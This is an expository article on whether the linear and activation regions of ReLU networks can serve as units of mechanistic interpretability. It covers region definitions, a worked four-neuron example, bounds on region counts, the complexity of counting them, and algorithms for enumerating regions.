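# Can the linear regions of ReLU networks serve as units of mechanistic explanation?

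## What a linear region is and what a unit of explanation must do

An artificial neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through a series of layers of neurons, and returns another list, such as a score for each class the image might belong to. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training sets the weights and biases, and someone who reads through several million of them will learn almost nothing about how the network computes its output.

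The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is one of the most common choices for the nonlinear function. It computes max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its graph has two straight pieces, and a network that uses it is also piecewise linear. The network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, and within each region it computes a single affine function, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset. There may be an enormous number of regions, but the function within each one is simple.

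That makes the regions tempting as units for explaining what a trained network does. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) explicitly proposed this in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Judging their proposal requires knowing exactly what a region is and what a unit of explanation should do.

### Patterns, regions and local linear maps

For a given input, each ReLU neuron in a trained network is either on (its weighted sum plus bias is positive) or off. The list of these states is the input's activation pattern, which some papers call a spline code, a neural code or a sign sequence. All inputs that share a pattern form an activation region.

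A toy network with two inputs and four neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

g = ReLU(f − 0.5)

The three neurons of the first layer switch on and off along the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but the lines cut the plane into only seven pieces. The missing pattern has the first two neurons off and the third on, which would require x1 and x2 to add up to more than 1 with neither of them positive. Such gaps are normal. In the six-neuron toy network in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020), only 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur.

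The second-layer neuron switches where f = 0.5, and f has a different formula in each of the seven pieces. Below the horizontal axis, with x1 positive and the third neuron off, f is x1, so the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0.5. In the triangle where both inputs are positive and sum to less than 1, f is x1 + x2, so the boundary is the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 0.5. To the left of the vertical axis, the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 0.5. These segments join at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) to form one bent line. It splits three of the seven pieces, which makes ten activation regions. It misses the other four because f is 0 throughout one of them and at least 1 throughout the rest.

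| Pattern | Inputs | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 < x1 ≤ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 | 0 |
| 0100 | x1 ≤ 0, 0 < x2 ≤ 0.5 | x2 | 0 |
| 1100 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5 | x1 + x2 | 0 |
| 1101 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, 0.5 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 |
| 1001 | x1 > 0.5, x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x1 | x1 − 0.5 |
| 0101 | x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0.5, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | x2 | x2 − 0.5 |
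| 1111 | x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1011 | x2 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − x2 | 0.5 − x2 |
| 0111 | x1 ≤ 0, x1 + x2 > 1 | 1 − x1 | 0.5 − x1 |

The same geometry holds in general. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, for almost all weights, the boundary of a deeper neuron is a hyperplane inside each activation region of the layers before it and can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. The paper also proves that every activation region is convex. This is because, given the states of all earlier neurons, the condition for the next neuron to be on is a linear inequality, and sets defined by linear inequalities are convex.

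The affine function of a region, its local linear map, follows from the pattern by a short calculation. For each layer, write the on/off states along the diagonal of a matrix D, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Inside the region, applying ReLU is the same thing as multiplying by this mask. For a network with L hidden layers the matrix of the map is therefore

A = W(out) · D(L) · W(L) · … · D(1) · W(1),

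where each W is the weight matrix of a layer. The offset is what remains when the biases pass through the same masked layers. Sudjianto and colleagues give the full formula.

The toy network's first-layer weights have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with biases 0, 0 and −1. Its second-layer weights are (1, 1, −1), with bias −0.5. At the input (0.3, 0.4), the first-layer totals are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.3, so the first two neurons are on and the third is off. Then f = 0.7 and the second-layer total is 0.2, so the last neuron is also on and the pattern is 1101. Because the third neuron is off, the mask sets its second-layer weight to zero, leaving (1, 1, 0). Multiplying this by the first-layer weights gives the matrix (1, 1), and the offset is −0.5. So for this pattern g = x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is 0.2 at this input.

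This formula is exact for every input in the region, even those far from (0.3, 0.4), but it stops applying at the line x1 + x2 = 1. On the other side, the third neuron becomes active, all the second-layer weights apply, and the matrix becomes (0, 0) with offset 0.5. The two activation patterns differ in only one neuron, a Hamming distance of 1, but the first map increases with both inputs while the second is constant. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar maps as long as no neuron has unusually large weights. That is plausible for a layer of a thousand neurons, but clearly less so for a layer of three.

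### Activation regions and linear regions

The activation regions in the first four rows of the table all have g = 0. They adjoin one another and together fill the set where x1, x2 and x1 + x2 are all at most 0.5. Someone who could observe only g could not tell them apart. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function, so these four activation regions form a single linear region. The toy network has ten activation regions and seven linear regions.

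Hanin and Rolnick point out that researchers often conflate activation regions with linear regions. They describe two ways in which activation regions can merge into one linear region. An entire layer may be off, so that the output no longer depends on anything upstream, as happens in the toy network, whose second layer has a single neuron. Or the network may happen to compute the same affine function on two neighbouring regions, which requires a special configuration of weights. They prove that for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are usually close. The shapes can still differ. Activation regions are always convex, but a network that computes ReLU(min(x1, x2)) is zero everywhere outside the positive quadrant, so that whole area is one L-shaped linear region.

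"Linear region" has more than one meaning in the literature. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) collects six definitions that are not equivalent, and traces several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between them. Two of the definitions depend on the network and its neurons. The other four depend only on the function the network computes, and differ over whether a region must be convex, connected or open. (The definition above is the paper's "open connected region".) The toy network has ten regions by the first two definitions and seven by the other four. The definitions disagree more on one of the paper's own examples, a network with six hidden neurons, which has seven, five, four or three regions depending on the definition. A published count of regions is therefore hard to interpret without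 knowing which definition was used. A program that records on/off patterns counts activation regions, however its output is labelled.

### What mechanistic explanation is after

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a network's internal computation produces its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. When a test fails, the researcher revises either the proposals or the division into parts.

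So we have to choose the parts first, and a bad choice undermines the rest of the explanation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) warns that "our analyses will be doomed" if we make wrong assumptions about the basic units.

Neurons were the obvious first candidate, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists and to adjectives like "small" and "tired". Researchers looking for monosemantic units, which have one meaning, moved from single neurons to directions. A direction is a linear combination of neurons, taken to represent one feature. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are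 not at right angles to one another, which is called superposition. Researchers therefore look for the directions with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

Dictionary entries are not an established unit of explanation either, so there is no agreed unit that linear regions would have to replace. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and that many entries can be decomposed into others: an entry for "Einstein" decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, dictionary elements and circuit components as competing meanings of "feature",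 and attributes the confusion to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Linear regions differ in kind from other candidate units, such as neurons and directions. An input activates many neurons or directions at once, each to its own degree, but it lies in exactly one region. That region's activation pattern specifies whether each neuron is on or off.

### Five requirements

Black and colleagues open with a standard of their own: a good unit discards unnecessary detail about the network and keeps what matters, which makes it a less "leaky" abstraction. That seems right, but it is too loose to test. Read together with more recent work, it comes apart into five requirements:

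1. The unit describes the network's computation exactly, or nearly so.
2. Few units cover many inputs.
3. Inputs that share a unit share a meaning.
4. The units combine into an account of the whole network.
5. The unit survives changes that leave the network's function alone.

Regions meet the first requirement by construction, because the masked product is the network's computation. This exactness is an advantage over methods that approximate activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its performance fell to that of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute. But exactness is not enough, because the raw weights also describe the network exactly and no one regards them as an explanation.

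An explanation should therefore use few units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that good explanations compress what they explain by exploiting its regularities, and they would judge rival explanations on both accuracy and simplicity. Sharkey and colleagues point out that if only accuracy counts, a dictionary can always reduce its errors by growing, until it has one entry per data point and explains nothing. A table listing the answer for every input has the same defect. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, note that for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, the table would need 2^100 rows, or about 10^30. Linear regions are open to the same objection, because seven formulas, each with its own domain, are already a longer description than the four-neuron network they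 came from.

Shared meaning is harder to measure. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better after being given an explanation of a component, and whether several people independently interpret the component in the same way. They add that a network may use concepts for which humans have no word, so a region may be meaningful even if nobody can name it. With linear regions, though, the more likely mistake is to see meaning where there is little. Black and colleagues argue that small enough regions of activation space should be monosemantic, because networks treat similar activations similarly. This is surely right, but it applies equally to any small ball drawn around a point, and a region that contains a single training image has a single meaning simply because it contains only one image. Evidence on the third requirement therefore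 matters only when the units also meet the second.

The fourth requirement comes from Leask and colleagues, who want units that people can understand one by one and that collectively explain what the network does. A partition of the inputs does not by itself provide such an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the simplest version, which sorts inputs into clusters and treats each cluster as a stand-in for the model's behaviour. They grant that this compresses and can be tested, but it gives no chain of causes from input to output. Activation regions do better than plain clusters here, because the pattern records which neurons passed on a signal at each layer. But the regions don't build on one another in any obvious way. In the table, the x1 in the formulas x1 + x2 − 0.5 and x1 − 0.5 comes from the same neuron, but the formulas don't show this. Black and colleagues likewise concede that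 their approach does not yet break a network's representations into features that can be understood independently.

The last requirement keeps researchers from mistaking an artifact of the chosen coordinates for a fact about the model. Researchers can often rewrite a network's internal coordinates without changing any output. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, argues that a quantity presented as a property of the function must stay the same under every such rewriting. He tested a standard procedure for counting the significant dimensions of a language model's activations. Across five models, rewriting the coordinates reversed a median of 26 percent of the yes-or-no decisions based on the procedure, while rerunning it with a new random seed reversed none of 1,200 decisions.

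Two well-known changes to a ReLU layer's weights leave both the network's function and its activation regions unchanged. Reordering the neurons only reorders the digits of the activation pattern, and doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves every on/off state as it was. Adding a neuron that doesn't affect the output, however, can change the activation regions. If we add a first-layer neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) with zero outgoing weight to the toy network, g and its seven linear regions stay the same, but the line x1 = x2 cuts four activation regions in two, raising their number from ten to fourteen.

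How much this should count against activation regions is debatable. A mechanistic explanation concerns how a particular network computes its function, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require it to refer to real entities inside the model. Two networks may compute the same function in different ways, and good explanations of them should then differ. Karasan, too, applies his criterion only to quantities interpreted as properties of the function or its inputs, rather than of one choice of coordinates. It is probably sensible, then, to require linear regions for claims about the function but allow activation regions for claims about the mechanism, provided that idle neurons like the one above do not produce the result.

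## How many regions a network can have and how many to expect

Linear regions can meet the second requirement, that few units cover many inputs, only if a network does not have too many regions. The maximum number of regions, the number in a typical network, and how hard they are to count are separate questions.

### One hidden layer

In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on and off along a hyperplane: a point on a line, a line in a plane, a plane in ordinary space. Suppose the n hyperplanes are in general position, so that no two are parallel, no more than d pass through one point, and small shifts never change the number of regions. Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 theorem on such arrangements then gives the count exactly:

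R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. To see why, add the hyperplanes one at a time. A new hyperplane cuts in two every region that it passes through. The n − 1 earlier ones divide the new one into R(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, each of which lies in a different region, so R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1). This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle, and it leads to the sum above.

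For the toy network's first layer, with three neurons and two inputs, the formula gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For 16 neurons and four inputs it gives 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517, which is under 4 percent of the 65,536 conceivable patterns. If there are no more neurons than inputs, every pattern occurs and the count is 2^n. If neurons greatly outnumber inputs, the last term dominates and the count is close to n^d/d!.

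If a one-layer network's weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, its hyperplanes are in general position with probability one. So all one-layer networks of a given size, trained or not, have the same number of activation regions, barring exact coincidences. Training can move and reshape the regions, but their number doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

### How depth can multiply regions

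With more layers the count depends on the weights, and it can be much larger. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this by folding. A small version of their construction needs one input and two neurons per layer:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. The layer folds the interval in half, so x and 1 − x give the same output. The next layer can absorb the subtraction into its own weights and apply T again. This affects both halves of the original interval in the same way, so T(T(x)) has four linear pieces between 0 and 1. Ten such layers produce 1,024 pieces with 20 neurons, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons produces at most 21.

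With d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues split each layer into d groups of neurons and let each group fold one coordinate. The last layer then cuts the folded cube with hyperplanes in general position. For L layers of widths n1, …, nL, each at least d, this proves that the maximum number of regions is at least

⌊n1/d⌋^d · … · ⌊n(L−1)/d⌋^d · R(nL, d),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Two layers of 64 neurons with two inputs can therefore have at least 32² × 2,081 = 2,130,944 regions, against 8,257 for one layer of 128.

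An easy upper limit is 2^N for a network with N neurons, since there are no more on/off patterns than that. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, prove a much tighter one. They use the fact that if only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output there varies in at most k dimensions, and no later layer can restore the lost ones. Later boundaries then have fewer independent directions in which to cut the region. Their bound is the sum of the products

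C(n1, j1) · C(n2, j2) · … · C(nL, jL)

over all whole numbers j1, …, jL for which each j is at most d, at most the width of its own layer, and at most n − j for every earlier layer. For two inputs and two layers of 64 it comes to 2,081² = 4,330,561, about twice what folding achieves. A narrow early layer lowers the bound more than a narrow late one. In the extreme case of a single neuron in the first layer, all later boundaries are parallel.

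Along a straight line the bound becomes very simple. Suppose the earlier layers have already divided the line into intervals. Within each interval the input to every neuron of the next layer is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once. A layer of n neurons therefore cuts each interval into at most n + 1 pieces, and the whole network produces at most

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) … (nL + 1)

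pieces. For two layers of 64 this is 65 × 65 = 4,225. Serra and colleagues prove that some network with one input attains this maximum whenever every layer has at least three neurons. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove the upper bound for any straight segment through an input space of any dimension.

Depth loses this advantage when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons. Serra and colleagues show that a single layer can then have more regions than the same neurons arranged in several equal layers, because the single layer can realise all 2^N patterns of its N neurons and the deeper network cannot. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image. One layer of 128 neurons can divide this input space into 2^128 regions, or about 3.4 × 10^38, while the upper bound for two layers of 64 is about 54 percent of that.

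### What random weights produce

Folding requires carefully chosen weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that small changes to these weights don't reduce a high region count, because every region has some volume and a small enough change won't eliminate it. A random network therefore has a positive chance of reaching a high count, though they add that this chance may be very small.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, worked out what happens on average. In a freshly initialised network, the expected number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the total number of neurons, however they are arranged in layers. The average distance from an input to the nearest region boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, their other paper of that year, Hanin and Rolnick extended the count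 to d dimensions. For any sufficiently large cube in input space, the expected number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^d / d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N otherwise.

T is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. They also argue, less formally, that the total over the whole input space should be about N^d/d!, the same as for one layer.

| | One input | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
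| One layer of 128, maximum | 129 | 8,257 |
| Two layers of 64, maximum | 4,225 | between 2,130,944 and 4,330,561 |
| Two layers of 64, expected with random weights | about 129 | about 8,200 |

The theorem assumes that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick believe that a similar result holds for them. It also makes four assumptions about the random weights and biases:

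- The weights have a continuous distribution.
- The biases still have a continuous distribution once all the weights and other biases are fixed.
- The gradient of each neuron's input, meaning how steeply it changes as the network's input moves, has bounded moments, controlled by one constant for all neurons.
- The biases are spread out, so that their probability density has an upper limit.

The result depends mainly on the last two assumptions, as the case of one input shows. A piece ends wherever some neuron's weighted sum, before the bias is added, crosses the level set by that neuron's bias. If the bias is random, the expected number of crossings is at most the total distance the sum moves up and down, multiplied by the highest density of the bias. That distance is at most the typical slope times the length of the interval. Each neuron therefore adds at most a constant number of expected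 crossings per unit of length, so the expected total is at most proportional to N.

The folding network can exceed this limit because it is extremely steep. After ten folds its slope is 1,024, so its output sweeps between 0 and 1 over a thousand times and crosses almost any level in between on every sweep. Slopes stay moderate under standard random initialisation when layers are wide relative to the network's depth. Such a network could still have many crossings if its biases sat exactly where small oscillations occur, but random biases hardly ever do.

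For d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick count corners instead of crossings. Inside a cube, every region is a bounded convex polytope, so it has at least one corner. A corner inside the cube is a point where d boundaries meet, and at most 2^d regions can share it. There are C(N, d) ways to choose the d neurons, and the same reasoning about slopes and biases limits the number of corners each choice produces per unit of volume. Since C(N, d) is at most N^d/d!, the bound follows once T includes the remaining factors and accounts for the corners on the cube's faces.

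This gives only an upper limit. Hanin and Rolnick also explain why deep and shallow networks should have similar numbers of regions. Standard initialisation gives the gradients the same average size and spread in every layer, so a neuron in the tenth layer should add about as many regions as one in the first. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, confirm this for one input in the limit of very wide layers, where each neuron switches once on average over the whole line. The switches of deeper neurons are more spread out, though. With biases of standard deviation 1, their formula gives an average of 0.5 switches between −1 and 1 for a neuron in the second layer and 0.3 for one in the eighth. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows similar counts for two randomly initialised networks, with 114 pieces for the shallow one and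 110 for the deep one.

The theorem allows the weights to depend on one another, so it also covers the random outcome of a training run. But its constants can change during training, and Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees they stay small. In the small networks they trained, the number of regions stayed within a small factor of its initial value. Qi and colleagues found indirect evidence that training has trouble producing many regions. They trained networks with three layers of equal width to reproduce one-dimensional functions with a known number of linear pieces. For 16 pieces, the line bound requires at least five neurons, but the smallest network that succeeded had 144. For 24 and 32 pieces, no network succeeded, even with 192 neurons.

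The result is also weaker for images than for two inputs. When a network has no more neurons than inputs, the theorem gives only the trivial limit 2^N. When it has more, a different formula applies, but even with T = 1 that formula drops below 2^N only when there are about three times as many neurons as inputs. "Surprisingly few" means few compared with the exponential maximum, and with 784 input dimensions the number can still be enormous.

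### Six definitions of a region

We have to define a region before we can ask how hard regions are to count. The table lists the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues collected and the number of regions each gives for their six-neuron example, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| Definition | What counts as one region | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same on/off pattern, even if they form only a line or a point | 7 |
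| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set has full dimension | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra, fitted face to face, with one affine function on each | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set with one affine function | 3 |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible closed, connected set of full dimension with one affine function | 3 |
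| Affine region | All inputs on which the network computes the same affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The count never increases from one row to the next. In this example, it drops from seven to five because two of the seven patterns occur only on lower-dimensional sets. The function has three formulas, 0, −x and −y, but the area where −y applies is not convex, so there are four pieces under the third definition. When only a thin bridge, such as a line segment, joins two areas with the same formula, they count as one region under the closed connected definition and two under the open one.

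The papers cited above define regions differently. Montúfar and colleagues use closed connected regions, Serra and colleagues count activation patterns, and Hanin and Rolnick use both proper activation regions and open connected regions. The choice of definition has little effect on the order of magnitude for typical weights, but it considerably affects how hard the regions are to count.

### How hard counting is

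Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. A fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which computer scientists consider impossible.

For a single layer with ordinary real-valued weights, the total number of regions is easy to find, because the hyperplanes are in general position and the formula takes seconds to evaluate. The hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes all pass through the origin and line up in special ways, with weights that encode the connections of a graph.

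Under the last four definitions, deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with n true-or-false variables into a network with n inputs. If no assignment of the variables makes the formula true, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one region. Each assignment that makes it true produces a small bump near the corresponding corner of a cube, so the network has more than one region. A fast test for a second region would therefore give a fast solution to the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

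Rough estimates are no easier in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues use three hidden layers to give every bump exactly 2^n regions. The network then has either one region or at least 2^n + 1, and it is NP-hard to tell which. These results on deciding and approximating do not cover the two definitions based on activation patterns. Under those definitions, deciding whether there is more than one region is trivial, because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates a boundary.

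These results all concern the worst case, and many computations are still feasible in practice. Linear programming can check in a reasonable time whether any input produces a given activation pattern. One pass through the network and a few matrix products give the pattern and local linear map for a given input. Serra and colleagues counted every region within the valid range of pixel values for small MNIST classifiers with 22 hidden neurons, which have at most about 4.2 million patterns. For larger networks, exact counts are feasible on two-dimensional slices. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether faster algorithms exist for networks trained by gradient descent, and networks built to encode logic puzzles are poor evidence against such algorithms.

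The more serious obstacle to a complete list is its length, which no algorithm can reduce. With 784 inputs and one layer of 10,000 neurons, the exact formula gives about 10^1192 regions. Only some of them contain valid images, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to write down. Hanin and Rolnick's reasoning suggests a similar total for a random deep network with the same number of neurons.

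Explaining a large network by its regions therefore requires either sampling the regions or grouping them. The obvious sample is the regions that contain data. MNIST's 60,000 training images occupy at most 60,000 regions, but explaining those regions helps with a new image only if the image falls into one of them or into a region where the network computes a similar map.

Grouping could in principle work very well, because even a large number of regions can have a short explanation if they repeat in a regular way. For example, "fold the interval in half ten times" describes all 1,024 pieces of the folding network. Montúfar and colleagues looked for such folding in a trained network by finding pairs of inputs that give a hidden neuron exactly the same value. These pairs are weak evidence of folding, since almost any function that turns many numbers into one will give some different inputs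 the same value. If typical networks have far fewer regions than folding allows, there is also little reason to expect their regions to be copies of one another. Evidence of any regularity that would justify grouping them has to come from measurements on trained networks.

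## How to measure the regions of a trained network

Once the states of the earlier neurons are fixed, a neuron's weighted sum plus bias is an affine function of the input, so we can calculate where the neuron switches on or off instead of searching by trial and error. All exact methods for finding regions do this. They differ in how much of the input space they cover, which may be a line, a plane or the whole space. Methods that cover more of it can only handle smaller networks.

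### Along a line

Qi and colleagues split a line segment layer by layer:

1. Start with the whole segment as one interval.
2. On each interval, write the total of every neuron in the next layer as a slope times the position plus a constant.
3. Solve for the position where each total is zero, and cut the interval at every solution that falls inside it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer.

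Take the toy network on the line x2 = 0.2, with x1 running from −1 to 2. The first-layer totals are x1, 0.2 and x1 − 0.8. The first neuron switches at x1 = 0 and the third at x1 = 0.8, while the second is on throughout, so there are three intervals. On these, the second-layer neuron's total is −0.3, then x1 − 0.3, then 0.5. Only x1 − 0.3 reaches zero inside its own interval, at x1 = 0.3. This makes four intervals in all:

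| x1 | Pattern | g |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0100 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.3 | 1100 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 1101 | x1 − 0.3 |
| 0.8 to 2 | 1111 | 0.5 |

The switch at x1 = 0 doesn't affect the output, because g is 0 on both sides. Qi and colleagues define the count along a line as the smallest number of affine pieces in the output, which is three here, but their procedure returns the number of intervals, which is four. To get the number of pieces, we have to merge neighbouring intervals on which the output has the same slope. This never merges intervals with different local linear maps. The network's function is continuous, so neighbouring maps agree along their shared boundary, and if they differ elsewhere, the output's slope changes where the line crosses that boundary.

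Activation regions are convex, so a line enters each of them at most once, and four intervals correspond to four activation regions. Linear regions need not be convex. A line can leave an L-shaped region and enter it again, in which case the output along the line has more pieces than the number of linear regions the line crosses.

The method works for any number of inputs. It also takes little compute, because a typical line crosses roughly as many boundaries as the network has neurons. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) followed networks of 48, 96 and 192 neurons through 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The number of pieces along lines from the origin stayed close to the number of neurons throughout.

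We can also start at one point and step along a line from boundary to boundary, instead of splitting a whole segment. If a neuron's total is z and changes at rate r per unit of distance along the line, the neuron will switch after a distance of −z/r, if this is positive. The neuron with the smallest positive distance switches next. We then flip that neuron's state, recompute the rates and continue.

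On the toy line, the four totals at x1 = −1 are −1, 0.2, −1.8 and −0.3, and they change at rates 1, 0, 1 and 0 as x1 increases. The first neuron switches after a distance of 1, so the first step ends at x1 = 0. With that neuron on, the second-layer total rises from −0.3 at rate 1 and reaches zero at x1 = 0.3. Its rate was 0 before the first step, so it looked as if this neuron would never switch. Only the nearest predicted switch is reliable, because each switch can change the rates in later layers. Stepping is useful for studying the surroundings of one input, because we can stop after a few regions.

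The same calculation gives the distance from an input to the nearest boundary in any direction. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) divides the size of a neuron's total by the length of its gradient, the vector of the total's rates of change with respect to each input. At the point (0.3, 0.4), this gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.21 and 0.14 for the four neurons of the toy network, so the nearest boundary is the fourth neuron's, x1 + x2 = 0.5. The smallest distance is always exact, but the others may be wrong because a boundary can bend before it reaches the predicted point.

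### On a plane

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute every region on a two-dimensional slice through the input space:

1. Choose a plane and draw a polygon in it as a frame.
2. Each first-layer boundary meets the plane in a line. Find all the points where these lines cross one another or the frame.
3. Join neighbouring points along each line. The smallest closed loops in the resulting graph enclose the regions.
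4. Inside each loop, use the local linear map to turn the next layer's neurons into lines, and repeat.

SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds in a random layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs. It needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions in VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though Humayun and colleagues had first simplified their VGG networks by replacing an early operation that takes the maximum of neighbouring values with one that averages them. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves for future research how to extend the method efficiently to slices of more than two dimensions.

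The average number of sides per region provides a simple check on the results for a slice. If the frame has four sides and no more than two boundaries meet at any point, the average is exactly four for any network. If there are V crossings inside the frame and B points where a boundary meets the frame, each crossing is a corner of four regions, each meeting point is a corner of two, and each corner of the frame belongs to one. The regions therefore have 4V + 2B + 4 corners in total, and therefore as many sides. Euler's formula for planar graphs gives V + B/2 + 1 regions, exactly a quarter of that total. A large square around the toy network has V = 5 and B = 8, and its ten regions have 40 corners.

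Humayun and colleagues report an average of four sides per region for every network in their comparison of architectures, as expected. The average therefore provides no information about what a network has learned, but a value other than four can indicate a mistake.

### In the whole input space

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, list all regions by moving from each one to its neighbours:

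1. Run any input through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. For each neuron, write the condition for staying in its current state as a linear inequality in the inputs. Together, the inequalities describe the region.
3. Test whether each inequality forms a face of the region. To do this, loosen it slightly, keep all the others, and calculate how far one can now go in its direction. If that is beyond the original limit, the inequality forms a face.
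4. For each face, flip the state of its neuron. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side. Put it in a queue if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the queue and return to step 2. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 3 is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. In the toy network, the region with pattern 1100 has the conditions x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5. If we loosen the third condition to x1 + x2 ≤ 2, the fourth still keeps x1 + x2 at or below 0.5, so the third doesn't form a face of the region. Flipping the third neuron would give the pattern 1110, which no input produces.

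The search solves one linear program for each neuron in each region. For a network with 64 neurons and five million regions, that is about 320 million. Gaines and Bi spread the work over 32 processors, and their largest networks took up to twelve hours.

Other methods avoid part of this work. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) builds the possible patterns as a tree. The method also handles skip connections, which add the output of one layer to the input of a much later one. In untrained networks with six layers of five neurons, these connections raised the average number of regions from 118 to 207 without adding neurons. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches only a bounded part of the input space, such as the range of valid pixel values. It splits this part one layer at a time and ignores boundaries that don't pass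 through it. It also handles convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image.

### Counts and neighbours in small networks

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and listed every region of each network. The table shows average results for four layers of 16 neurons and the exact number of regions for a single layer of 64 neurons.

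| Inputs | Regions, four layers of 16 | Regions, one layer of 64 | Average number of neighbours, four layers of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 5,030,000 | 8,303,633 | 9.80 |

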